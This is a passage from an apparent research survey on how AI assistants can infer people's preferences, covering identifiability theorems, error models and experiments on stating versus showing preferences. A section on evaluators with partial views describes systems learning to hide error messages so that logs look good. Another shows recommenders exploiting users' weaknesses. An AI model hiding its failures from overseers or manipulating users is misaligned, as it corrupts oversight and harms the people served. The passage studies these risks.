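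Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is noticeably more complex than the absurd ones. One reason they give is that a full account of human error would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, thinking about digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, so a judgement about someone's errors contains information that isn't in her behaviour.

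One objection is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, called normative assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of assuming that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Such assumptions seem too obvious to state, but an assistant doesn't have them unless somebody supplies them.

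### Learning a person's biases from data

The error models of the first view avoid the theorem by assuming what kind of mistakes people make, but that assumption may be wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. An assistant that attributes her behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and delete the paper so that she can write it again.

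Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out some explanations but not the reversed one, so they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the assistant already knows what she wants in some tasks. For example, if the assistant knows that Maya wants to win at chess, it can learn from her games how far ahead she plans and use this to interpret her choice of flat. However, she may plan differently when she looks for a flat, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

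They tested the idea on simulated people moving around a grid with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. The twelve kinds of people included short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, and half of the twelve kinds also made random errors. They trained a neural network to learn how each kind planned, then measured how well an assistant would do if it acted on the inferred utilities.

| How the method modelled the person | Average share of the best possible result |
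|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumed noisy choice | 80% |
| Learned her planning from tasks with known utilities | 90% |
| Learned her planning, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| Learned her planning with no such starting point | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming either standard model. Without the extra assumption, however, the method learned almost nothing useful, as the last row shows. The network was also an imperfect planner. For a perfectly rational person, an exact model achieved 98 per cent of the best result, while the learned models achieved about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that assistants would need both data and known facts about human biases for the foreseeable future, though they expected better networks to reduce the loss from imperfect planning.

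### How wrong an error model can be

No model of human error will be exactly right, so designers need to know how much inaccuracy an assistant can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) show that an assistant that assumes people are perfectly rational can't tolerate any departure from that assumption, even with unlimited data.

The noisy-choice model can work under weaker assumptions. If the assistant only needs to find the best course of action, the person doesn't have to follow the formula, as long as she takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. Maya meets this condition if she is careless, but a smoker who wants to quit and usually lights up does not.

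An assistant may also need to rank the other options correctly, for instance because the best flat has gone. The noisy-choice model is reliable for this only if its sole error is a wrong value for β. Dividing β by ten and multiplying all the utilities by ten leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so an assistant that misjudges β will misjudge the strength of her preferences but eventually rank the options correctly.

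A wrong discount rate is more serious. Skalse and Abate first showed that an assistant that misjudges how much a person discounts the future isn't guaranteed to infer exactly the right ranking. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that a nearly correct rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking either, contrary to what they had presumed. On their scale from 0 to 1, even the smallest error in the rate can put the inferred utility function about 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated.

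Suppose Maya counts next year's benefits at 0.90 of their value today, and the assistant assumes 0.91. The assistant could add a gain of 91 now and a loss of 100 next year to its estimate of what some choice is worth to her. Using its own figure, these cancel out because 0.91 × 100 = 91, so the addition doesn't change its predictions and nothing Maya does could be evidence against it. Using Maya's figure, the pair is worth 91 − 90 = 1. If the gain and loss were a million times larger, the assistant's estimate would be wrong by a million.

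The same thing happens if the assistant is slightly wrong about how likely an action is to lead to each outcome. If an action gains a million when the street is quiet and loses a million when it is noisy, its expected value is zero at a 50 per cent chance of quiet and 20,000 at a 51 per cent chance.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. If β is 1, Maya picks A 50.05 per cent of the time if she values closeness more than quiet by 0.002, and 49.95 per cent of the time if she values quiet more by the same margin. A tiny mistake about how often she picks A would therefore reverse the inferred preference. The reversal would hardly matter if the flats were all she cared about, since so little is at stake. But Skalse and Abate prove that when the observed behaviour is slightly wrong, no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with utility can guarantee a good inference, even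 if all the candidate utility functions are the same size overall.

These theorems describe the worst case. An assistant that considers enormous, perfectly balanced gains and losses unlikely would avoid the errors in these examples. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the utility functions that an assistant considers, but the true one has to be among those that remain. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a roughly correct error model was often good enough, so typical results may be much better than the worst case. Designers can reasonably use such models, but an approximately correct model may not give approximately correct values, so they should check the result against other evidence.

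### Separating beliefs from utilities

A choice depends on what a person thinks will happen as well as on what she wants. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win, because very few hands beat hers. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he has been playing confidently. We could find out which explanation is right by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, because we would then know what she believes about them.

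*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves that a procedure of this kind works in a general model where a person's beliefs vary with the information she happens to receive. The procedure first offers her choices between outcomes that don't depend on anything unknown, which reveal her utilities. It then offers her choices between an uncertain option and a lottery with known odds. Suppose flat A is worth 1 to Maya if it is dry and 0 if it is damp. If she prefers a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1, and otherwise one worth 0, she thinks A is less than 70 per cent likely to be dry. Enough choices of this kind reveal how her beliefs vary.

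The procedure requires an outcome to be worth the same to her whatever else is true. Benavoli and colleagues point out that Savage needed a similar assumption to represent choices by separate probabilities and utilities. Without it, the value of an act is

V(act) = Σ p(s) × u(s, outcome)

where p(s) is the probability of each state of the world s, and the utility u can depend on the state as well as the outcome. Choices reveal only the products of p and u, so the assistant can't tell how much of each product comes from belief.

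Suppose one ticket pays $100 if flat A is damp, another pays $100 if it is dry, and Maya doesn't mind which she gets. If money is worth the same to her either way, she thinks damp is 50 per cent likely. But money might be worth four times as much to her if the flat is damp, for example because she would have to move out. In that case she thinks damp is 20 per cent likely, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. No choice between tickets like these can show which explanation is right.

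The difference matters once the assistant knows more than Maya does. If a surveyor puts the chance of damp at 20 per cent, a Maya who thought it was 50 per cent should now prefer the ticket that pays if the flat is dry, but a Maya who was right about the chance and needs the money more in a damp flat has no reason to change her mind. Benavoli and colleagues avoid the problem by learning the value of each act as a whole. The assistant can then predict her choices while her beliefs stay the same, but it can't work out what she would want if she had the surveyor's information.

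Economists usually get around this difficulty by assuming they know either people's utilities or their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study that assumed professional tennis players wanted to win, and could then infer how they thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) infers people's beliefs in a similar way, from choices between two cages in experiments where the reward for a correct answer is known. Random errors help here, as they do with preferences, because someone who always picks the cage she thinks is likelier reveals only whether the probability she assigns to each cage is above or below a half.

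The opposite assumption is that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This would be a poor assumption for Maya's assistant, because it rules out false beliefs. If she chose A believing it was quiet, the assistant would have to conclude that she didn't care much about quiet. Even when beliefs are correct, behaviour isn't enough to determine utilities. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are thirty utilities to find. Her probabilities of choosing each action add up to one in each situation, so her behaviour supplies only twenty independent numbers, and further assumptions have to supply the other ten.

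A person's false belief, like other biases, can help the assistant learn what she prefers if the assistant knows about it. Chan and colleagues describe two rewards that a person can reach only by risking a fall into a hole. A realistic person avoids both, whichever she prefers, while an optimist heads for the one she likes better.

Assistants usually don't know people's utilities or beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who find it costly to pay attention and may start with a wrong prior. In its simplest case, which leaves out unobserved differences between people, a researcher can infer part of their utility function and their cost of attention without knowing the prior. The researcher can infer only some features of the rest of the utility function without the prior. If other information supplies the rest, the researcher can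 infer the prior as well.

Results like these assume unlimited data. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies its methods to decisions made by language models, finds that adding lotteries with known odds makes it possible in principle to infer utilities, but not beliefs. At realistic sample sizes, however, the estimates of utility hardly improved. The assistant may therefore learn very little from a few of Maya's choices, even when a theorem guarantees that enough of them would resolve the question.

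### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

False beliefs also affect the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they prefer more common. Their preferences depend on what they think the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who see only part of what the system did in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

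In one of their examples, a system that can hide error messages installs software, and the evaluator sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention one of the programs, she can't tell whether the installation failed and the system hid the error, or the system never tried to install it. If she isn't suspicious enough, she will prefer this log to one that reports an error, and training will teach the system to hide its failures.

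Lang and colleagues prove that feedback of this kind rewards behaviour for looking good. The reasoning follows from a simple equation:

how good it looks = how good it is + overestimation − underestimation

If training produces behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse, the evaluator either overestimates it more than she would the best behaviour or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification when the system reduces underestimation by performing worse. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting on a detailed account of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

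A trainer who knew what the evaluator believed after seeing each log could interpret her feedback better. But some ambiguity may remain, because she can't express a preference between things that look the same to her. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system would have hidden an error, so her feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A learning system could therefore treat hiding errors as extremely valuable without contradicting her feedback.

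In another example, the system can either report a successful installation at great length or say nothing about it, and the evaluator's feedback fully determines the values. Lang and colleagues ran four tests with simulated evaluators. A standard learning system never found the best behaviour, while one that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three tests. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that test left some ambiguity.

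They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the model of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than the results on discount rates. How small the error has to be depends on the situation, and the guarantee weakens when very different events look almost the same to the evaluator.

This model requires people to assign a probability to every possible sequence of events in a computer, which nobody does. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and rewarded the wrong movement. A trainer who knows what they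 believed can count their approval in favour of grasping the ball.

In this model, an evaluator's score is the sum of the values she places on features, each weighted by how likely she thinks the feature is to be present. Suppose Maya scores her assistant's reports on flats. A short report leaves her 50 per cent sure that the assistant checked for damp, and she gives it 5. That score is consistent with a check being worth 10 to her and no check 0, or with 6 and 4. A report with a photograph makes her 90 per cent sure that the assistant checked, and she gives it 9. Only 10 and 0 fit both scores (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9). The assistant can therefore work out what a check is worth to her even though she was never certain that it had done one.

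Lang and Forré prove in general that the ambiguity disappears if the features of anything the system could do can be written as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes are present when she sees the various reports. Her beliefs don't have to be accurate, but they have to vary enough. If every report leaves Maya thinking there is no damp, her scores contain no information about how much she would mind it.

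The theory also assumes that the trainer knows how she interprets each report. Lang and Forré relax this assumption by allowing a richer model to replace hers, provided it can represent every combination of values and scores that hers could and still leaves no ambiguity. Adding features makes the model more likely to include the ones she uses, but a larger model may need more varied reports to remove the ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system and leave experiments to later work.

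### Using a model of error to exploit people

An assistant that knows Maya chooses badly when she is tired can suggest that she decide in the morning, but an estate agent who knows this can exploit it by calling her at eleven at night. Gorman and Armstrong argue that an AI system's knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than its knowledge of their values, because a system that knows only what people value has to offer them something worthwhile to achieve its goals.

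They illustrate this with a simulated recommendation system that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video relate to the user's preferences, and five to tricks that work on her, such as cliffhangers. The better a video matches either set, the more likely she is to finish it, but she benefits only from a match with her preferences. If that match is poor, she would have been better off doing something else.

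A system that had full information about the users got them to finish 77 per cent of its videos but left them worse off by about 2.4 units per video. A system that chose whatever they would enjoy most got them to finish only about 46 per cent, but they gained about 3 units. A system that started with information only about their preferences did less harm at first, then more as it learned which tricks worked. One that started with information about their weaknesses did the most harm at first, then less as it learned what they liked. Both eventually behaved like the system that had full information.

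Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour. This is hard because an assistant that learns from behaviour needs some assumption about errors, and they accept that somebody has to supply one. The simulation also gives at least as much reason to worry about a system's goal as about its knowledge, because every system that tried to get videos watched left users worse off, including the one that began with an accurate picture of their preferences.

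A good goal doesn't remove the danger completely. If an assistant wants the best outcome according to Maya's utility function and knows that she makes mistakes, it can often do better by taking the decision away from her or changing how she decides. Milli and colleagues argue that an assistant shouldn't always obey an irrational person, and Armstrong and Mindermann call this danger the darker side of that argument.

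Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an assistant overrides a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where they act badly by the standards of their own utility function. By this test, an advertisement that tells Maya about a flat she would like doesn't override her preferences, but one that pressures her into a flat she will regret does. The test works only if the assistant has already separated her values from her errors correctly. If it attributes her purchase to a new liking for the flat, the pressure seems to have helped her. The definition also has no neutral baseline, so an assistant that merely fails to make Maya perfectly rational counts as overriding her preferences too. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it doesn't yet capture self-determination, which she would lose if the assistant corrected all her mistakes without asking.

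## Stating, showing and being asked: experiments on how people convey preferences

An assistant can ask Maya what she wants, study her past choices, or let her write it instructions, rather than correct her choices without telling her. Researchers have tested all three methods on people, and how well each works depends partly on the person and partly on how the assistant asks.

### Choosing and pricing

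People can give opposite answers to two questions that ought to reveal the same preference. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave students pairs of bets with almost equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Students often chose the safer bet, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they usually wanted more for the riskier one. Of the 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one.

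A common explanation for these reversals is that people who set a price for a bet start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets give the odds more weight. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers who bet their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that flaws in the experiments caused the reversals, but their own experiments produced the same reversals.

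Maya might similarly say she prefers flat A, then name a higher rent for flat B. Random error doesn't explain the students' answers well, because it would also have produced many reversals in the opposite direction. An assistant that infers preferences therefore needs a different error model for each way of asking. People who think preferences are constructed can cite the reversals as evidence that the students worked out an answer only when asked. But the bets in each pair were almost equally good, so the experiments don't show that a change of wording can reverse a strong preference.

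### Written statements and past choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* compares what people write about their preferences with what their choices reveal. The 267 participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for known departures from expected utility theory. They then wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose for them between similar lotteries. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Next, they decided whether the system should receive their instructions or their 13 choices.

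Finally, they chose between lotteries in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the system's predictions. To determine each participant's bonus, the researchers drew one decision at random and played out the chosen lottery for money. The decision could be the participant's own or one the system had made from the instructions or the earlier choices, so participants had a reason to write good instructions and to pick the better source.

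The system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On average, it predicted the new choices as follows:

| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

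Claude could predict 65 per cent of choices without knowing anything about the participant. Written instructions raised this by 6 percentage points and past choices by 9. The difference is less than half a question out of 13, but it means that past choices improved the predictions about 1.5 times as much as instructions did. Two choices from the hard pairs, or two from the pairs that tested for departures, were enough to predict as well as a participant's instructions.

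The economic model in the last row is a version of the noisy-choice model whose utility function allows for dislike of risk. Its result was statistically indistinguishable from Claude's, and the two made the same prediction 80 per cent of the time. This supports inferring preferences from behaviour, at least in lotteries, where the assistant knows all the options and their odds.

The instructions seem to have done worse mainly because people found them hard to write. Instructions that Claude wrote from the same choices closed most of the gap, and averaged 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the participants' own. It also mattered which AI system wrote the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted 71 per cent of choices from its own instructions and 74 per cent from Claude's.

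Past choices gave better predictions than instructions for 46 per cent of participants, instructions gave better predictions for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Much of the difference depended on how often a participant departed from expected utility theory. Someone departs from the theory if, for example, they prefer $30 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $40, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $40 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the theory implies that the preference should stay the same.

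For participants who showed no such departures, the study's estimates are similar for the two sources, at 77 per cent for instructions and 78 per cent for choices. For those who showed four departures, the estimates fall to 61 per cent for instructions and 68 per cent for choices. Such people may have more complicated preferences that are harder to put into words.

The result can be interpreted another way, because the study counts a prediction as correct if it matches what the participant chose. Suppose someone writes "take the higher average payment" and then fails to do so because the numbers confuse her. An assistant that follows her instructions will score badly, although it may be doing what she wants. Since the same error can affect her earlier and later choices, the measure favours predictions based on past choices, whether those choices reflect a preference or a mistake.

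Participants were poor judges of which source would work better. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Most were trying to pick the better one, since 82 per cent picked a source that they expected to do at least as well as the other. On average, participants who picked their instructions were mistaken in believing that these would give better predictions. Those who picked their choices correctly expected the choices to give better predictions, but greatly overestimated the advantage. An assistant therefore can't settle how to learn Maya's preferences just by asking her which method she trusts.

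Giving the assistant both the instructions and the choices didn't solve the problem. In an earlier version of the study, with 147 participants, Claude did significantly worse with both than with the choices alone. In the larger study, the instructions and the choices led to different predictions about a quarter of the time. When given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67 per cent of its conflicting cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49 per cent of its own. So the weight an assistant gives a person's instructions may depend on which company trained it.

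A lottery has few features, and a researcher can collect 13 choices in minutes. Maya has chosen only three flats, all near her office, and flats differ in dozens of ways. An assistant would have far less evidence about each feature, so it might have to rely more on what she tells it. But she would also have more features to describe, which could make her instructions worse.

### Instructing an assistant to negotiate

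If people differ in how well they instruct an assistant, some will get worse results from the same technology. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* with negotiations over a used car. Each participant wrote instructions for an AI buyer and an AI seller, which then bargained with other participants' AI systems.

The buyer could get the car from a dealer for $22,000, and the seller could trade it in for $18,000, so a deal gave them $4,000 of gains to divide. At a price of $19,000, for example, the buyer gained $3,000 and the seller $1,000. If they didn't agree, neither gained anything. Participants earned a bonus that rose with their average gain in the two roles. They could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their instructions.

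Everyone had the same goal of getting a good price, so differences in taste should not have affected the results. Yet many negotiations ended in an even split and many in no deal. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Participants' measured characteristics explained about 16.9 per cent of the variation, and the text of their instructions explained 63 per cent. According to Bronevetsky's notes on a talk, *Agentic Interactions* (2026), differences between individual participants accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in total. These shares presumably overlap, since a person's characteristics affect what they write. Using more capable AI models made little difference.

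The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the ability to instruct an AI system well "machine fluency" and suggests it could become a new source of inequality. Gender and personality predicted how well participants did, even though the AI systems had no information about either. Some of these effects were the reverse of those in negotiations between people, including, according to Bronevetsky, the gender gap.

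The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can't be relied on to make up for poor instructions. It is weaker evidence about conveying preferences, because "get the best price" is easy to say. The hard part was writing a negotiating strategy, which an assistant trained to bargain could supply. Bronevetsky's notes suggest that such training would reduce the differences between people who share a goal, but that differences could become much larger if people wanted different things.

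An assistant can also interview people and write the instructions for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude asked 69 employees what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their AI representatives to negotiate. Their answers shaped the instructions for those representatives, which traded the employees' real belongings. Each employee had a budget of $100, and Anthropic promised to carry out the agreed trades. With an interview, people don't have to think of everything that good instructions should contain. But people who work at an AI company are probably better than most at explaining what they want to an AI system.

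### How often assistants ask

Most current assistants seldom ask for missing information when carrying out tasks in a web browser. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, gave nine AI models 74 tasks, such as comparing products or booking a stay. In one condition, the assistant received the full original instruction. In the others, a language model played one of 44 users, rewrote the request in that user's words, and answered any questions the assistant asked. The rewritten request could leave out requirements or add new ones.

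On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked questions 23 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8 per cent of the time. The other seven models each asked questions 5 per cent of the time or less. Only 24 per cent of the questions concerned a requirement the user had left out.

The models met an average of 69 per cent of the requirements with the original instructions, but only 44 per cent with the rewritten requests. The rate for rewritten requests was highest for simulated experts, at 50 per cent, and lowest for simulated older adults, at 40 per cent. As in the car negotiations, some people would get less from an assistant because of how they phrase their requests.

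Asking more questions would not fix this on its own. In about 60 per cent of the cases where a model lost points, it had acted on something the user asked for but got it wrong. Neither requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question nor showing it the user's profile was enough to recover the loss.

In another 11 per cent of these cases, the assistant had stopped because the user wanted it to. One simulated user, an older person hiring a freelancer, asked the assistant to confirm a fixed price before sending an offer. The assistant stopped without sending it. The automatic check recorded a failure, but the user gave the assistant five out of five. This supports letting people approve actions, but only to a limited extent, because language models played all the users and rated their satisfaction. It also shows that ordinary tests of task completion can penalise an assistant for seeking approval.

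Training can make assistants ask more often. In a test with vague and complete instructions, the assistant in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of the vague ones. It judged correctly whether to ask in about 84 per cent of all cases. Other methods that asked about equally often could differ a lot in how accurately they judged when to ask.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train a model to choose a sequence of questions. They start from a complete user profile, turn it into questions and answers, and remove the answers one by one. The model then learns to recover the profile by asking questions, usually moving from general to specific.

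### What good questions gain

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* compared a small language model with a version of the same model trained to ask useful questions. Each of the 76 participants completed six rounds, three with each model. In each round, the participant saw a photograph and wrote a request for an AI system to recreate it. The model then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop answering whenever they liked.

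| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Increase in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The questions increased the image's similarity to the photograph almost twice as much with the trained assistant, although participants answered fewer of them. Participants had to read and write more because the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer. The similarity scores come from a program that compares images, so they don't show whether a participant would have noticed the improvement or thought it worth the extra reading.

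Tests with simulated users suggest that the gain came from asking questions rather than from guessing better. When the users answered every question, the trained assistant recovered 78 per cent of the details that the researchers had removed from the requests, and the untrained one recovered 28 per cent. When neither assistant could ask questions, they recovered 14 and 15 per cent respectively.

Training an assistant with impatient simulated users gave no clear advantage, though it was meant to teach the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first. When tested with impatient users and a fixed number of questions, the assistant trained this way recovered 66 per cent of the details, while one trained on patient users recovered 69 per cent. Both tended to stop too early when they could decide how much to ask.

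These results support treating questions as a way to reduce an assistant's uncertainty about what a person wants. The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so the results also show how much people leave unsaid even when they know exactly what they want. Maya has nothing similar to consult when she describes her ideal flat, and she may form a preference while answering. If she does, the assistant can't score its questions by how much of an existing preference they recover.

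### What questions cost

Asking also takes up the person's attention and can make her less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as finding a flat in Chicago. An assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the rest straight away.

Each participant received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one of them. For example, if someone who wanted a smart lock within a week said she would rather install it herself, the assistant might recommend one that she could install but that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the mistake by comparing the answer with the list of requirements next to it. They then said whether they would use the answer as it was or wanted parts of it changed.

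| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but didn't report more trust in the assistant. They were also more likely to miss mistakes on the subjects the assistant had asked about, accepting 60 per cent of answers with such a mistake, compared with 43 per cent when the mistake was on the remaining subject. They may have assumed the assistant had dealt with anything it had asked about.

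Part of the effect could have come from getting a more suitable answer rather than from being asked. The assistant tailored its answer to the stated preferences of the people it asked, but chose among the possible preferences at random for everyone else. Some people may have accepted a faulty answer because the rest of it suited them better. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

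The finding matters for deference because an assistant that leaves the decision to Maya relies on her to catch its mistakes. If accepting a faulty answer harms her as much as accepting a correct one benefits her, the acceptance rates in the table imply that asking questions first makes her better off when more than about 46 per cent of the answers are correct. If the harm is ten times the benefit, more than about 90 per cent must be correct. These thresholds ignore any improvement in the answers themselves, which would favour asking. So for a lease, an assistant that asks about her preferences should also draw her attention to the requirements she still needs to check.

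Participants had little at stake, since they earned a flat £3 plus a £0.20 bonus for careful answers and didn't have to live with what they chose. Maya would probably read a lease more carefully. But comparing an answer with a short list is easier than most real checks. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted the broken requirement, but only one spotted an answer that contradicted its source.

### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

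To interpret people's choices correctly, an assistant also needs a realistic idea of how people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to predict people's choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to the choices that would maximise expected value than to the choices people made. When the models inferred preferences from someone's choices, they drew much the same conclusions as people do, because people also tend to interpret others as acting rationally.

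The lottery experiment gives some indirect evidence about newer models. When Claude Opus 4.5 described participants' preferences, it used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as participants did. Participants used "highest" and "chance" more often than Claude did. Claude may still describe people as if they calculated averages. But its descriptions predicted choices better than the participants' own words did, so this language doesn't seem to have done much harm.

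Claude predicted less accurately for people who departed more often from expected utility theory. It may overestimate how rational people are, or these people may simply be harder to predict. A model that allows for some of these departures gave similar results to the standard economic model, which suggests that a more realistic theory would not have helped much with only 13 choices per person. A more direct test of the first explanation would check whether Claude's wrong predictions lean towards the lottery with the higher expected value.

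An assistant that overestimates Maya's rationality will ask her too few questions, and this bias would be harder to detect in her case than in the lottery experiments. A researcher can calculate the expected value of a lottery and compare it with what people choose, but can't work out which flat a rational Maya would pick without first knowing how much she values quiet.

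## Combining the views: when should a bounded person trust the assistant?

An assistant that is wrong about how rational Maya is will also be wrong about what she wants, because it uses each estimate to work out the other. Her false beliefs and the things she has never thought of also affect her choices. One model could in principle cover all of these, but Maya would still have to decide whether to trust the assistant that uses it.

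### A joint model

Suppose the assistant is uncertain about Maya's utilities u, her beliefs b, the reliability of her choices β, and the set K of possibilities she is aware of. She values an option x at

V(x) = Σ b(s) × u(x, s)

where the sum runs only over the possibilities s in K. If she has never thought of damp, it contributes nothing to V, however much she would hate it. She then chooses by the noisy-choice formula with V in place of U, or by some richer model of error. When the assistant sees her choice, it updates its probabilities for all four unknowns together:

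P(u, b, β, K | choice) ∝ P(choice | u, b, β, K) × P(u, b, β, K)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

Suppose Maya picks flat A, which is damp. She may not mind damp, she may think the flat is dry, she may have chosen carelessly, or she may never have thought about damp. The assistant can learn a lot by mentioning damp and watching her reaction. But mentioning it adds damp to K, so the assistant can no longer observe how she would have chosen without the hint.

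If the assistant overlooked damp as well, it first has to revise its prior, as in the open-minded view. Norms would limit what the assistant may do with the model. For example, one might forbid it to keep quiet about damp to earn a commission.

More unknowns also mean more explanations for the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate utilities from errors, so a joint model needs even more assumptions about people than a model of error does.

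### What researchers have combined so far

Evans and colleagues infer preferences, false beliefs and biases together, although they note that a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. Their algorithm chooses among explanations that the researchers wrote in advance. Two newer systems build a model of the person to fit the situation. *AutoToM* (2025) selects the mental variables relevant to a question, such as goals and beliefs, and infers them jointly. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) builds its model from a description of the situation. Both model people as more or less rational, so they can adapt to what a person might believe but not to how she departs from rationality.

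*Goal Alignment* (2023) comes close to the joint model in outline. It draws on earlier work in which a person and an AI system differ in what they know about the task, how well they can reason about it, and what vocabulary they have for it. These differences correspond roughly to false belief, error and unawareness. The aim is to reconstruct what the person expected when she gave her instructions, then meet that expectation.

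*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed θ of an ordinary assistance game with a set of goals written in plain language, which can change in size and content. Someone planning a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for 12, add "no dairy" when asked, and mention brands later. The assistant's reward is the number of current goals it satisfies.

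Exact inference in such a game is intractable, so the GOOD system uses a language model to approximate it. After each round of conversation, the model proposes new sets of goals, including ones the user only implied, and discards unlikely ones. It then compares the remaining sets in pairs. The more likely set gets two win points and the other gets two loss points, so a set that wins three comparisons and loses one has a score of 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. The assistant acts on sets with a high score and low variance, and can ask about the others.

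In shopping, household and coding tasks, GOOD matched users' intentions better than systems that didn't track goals explicitly. The users were simulated, and language models did most of the judging. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal or converges on the right goals. The reward counts goals, so it gives "no dairy" the same weight as a favourite brand of flour, which would be a bad mistake if a guest had an allergy. GOOD also doesn't model users' errors separately, so it could record a slip of the tongue as a goal.

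Economists have studied delegation under unawareness, usually with agents who have their own interests. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study an agent who knows of options the principal has never considered. They give conditions under which the agent does best by leaving her unaware of relevant options, because restricting his choices then hurts her more. If she lets him make a new proposal later, she can draw only a rough conclusion from it and accepts many of his proposals, which benefits both of them.

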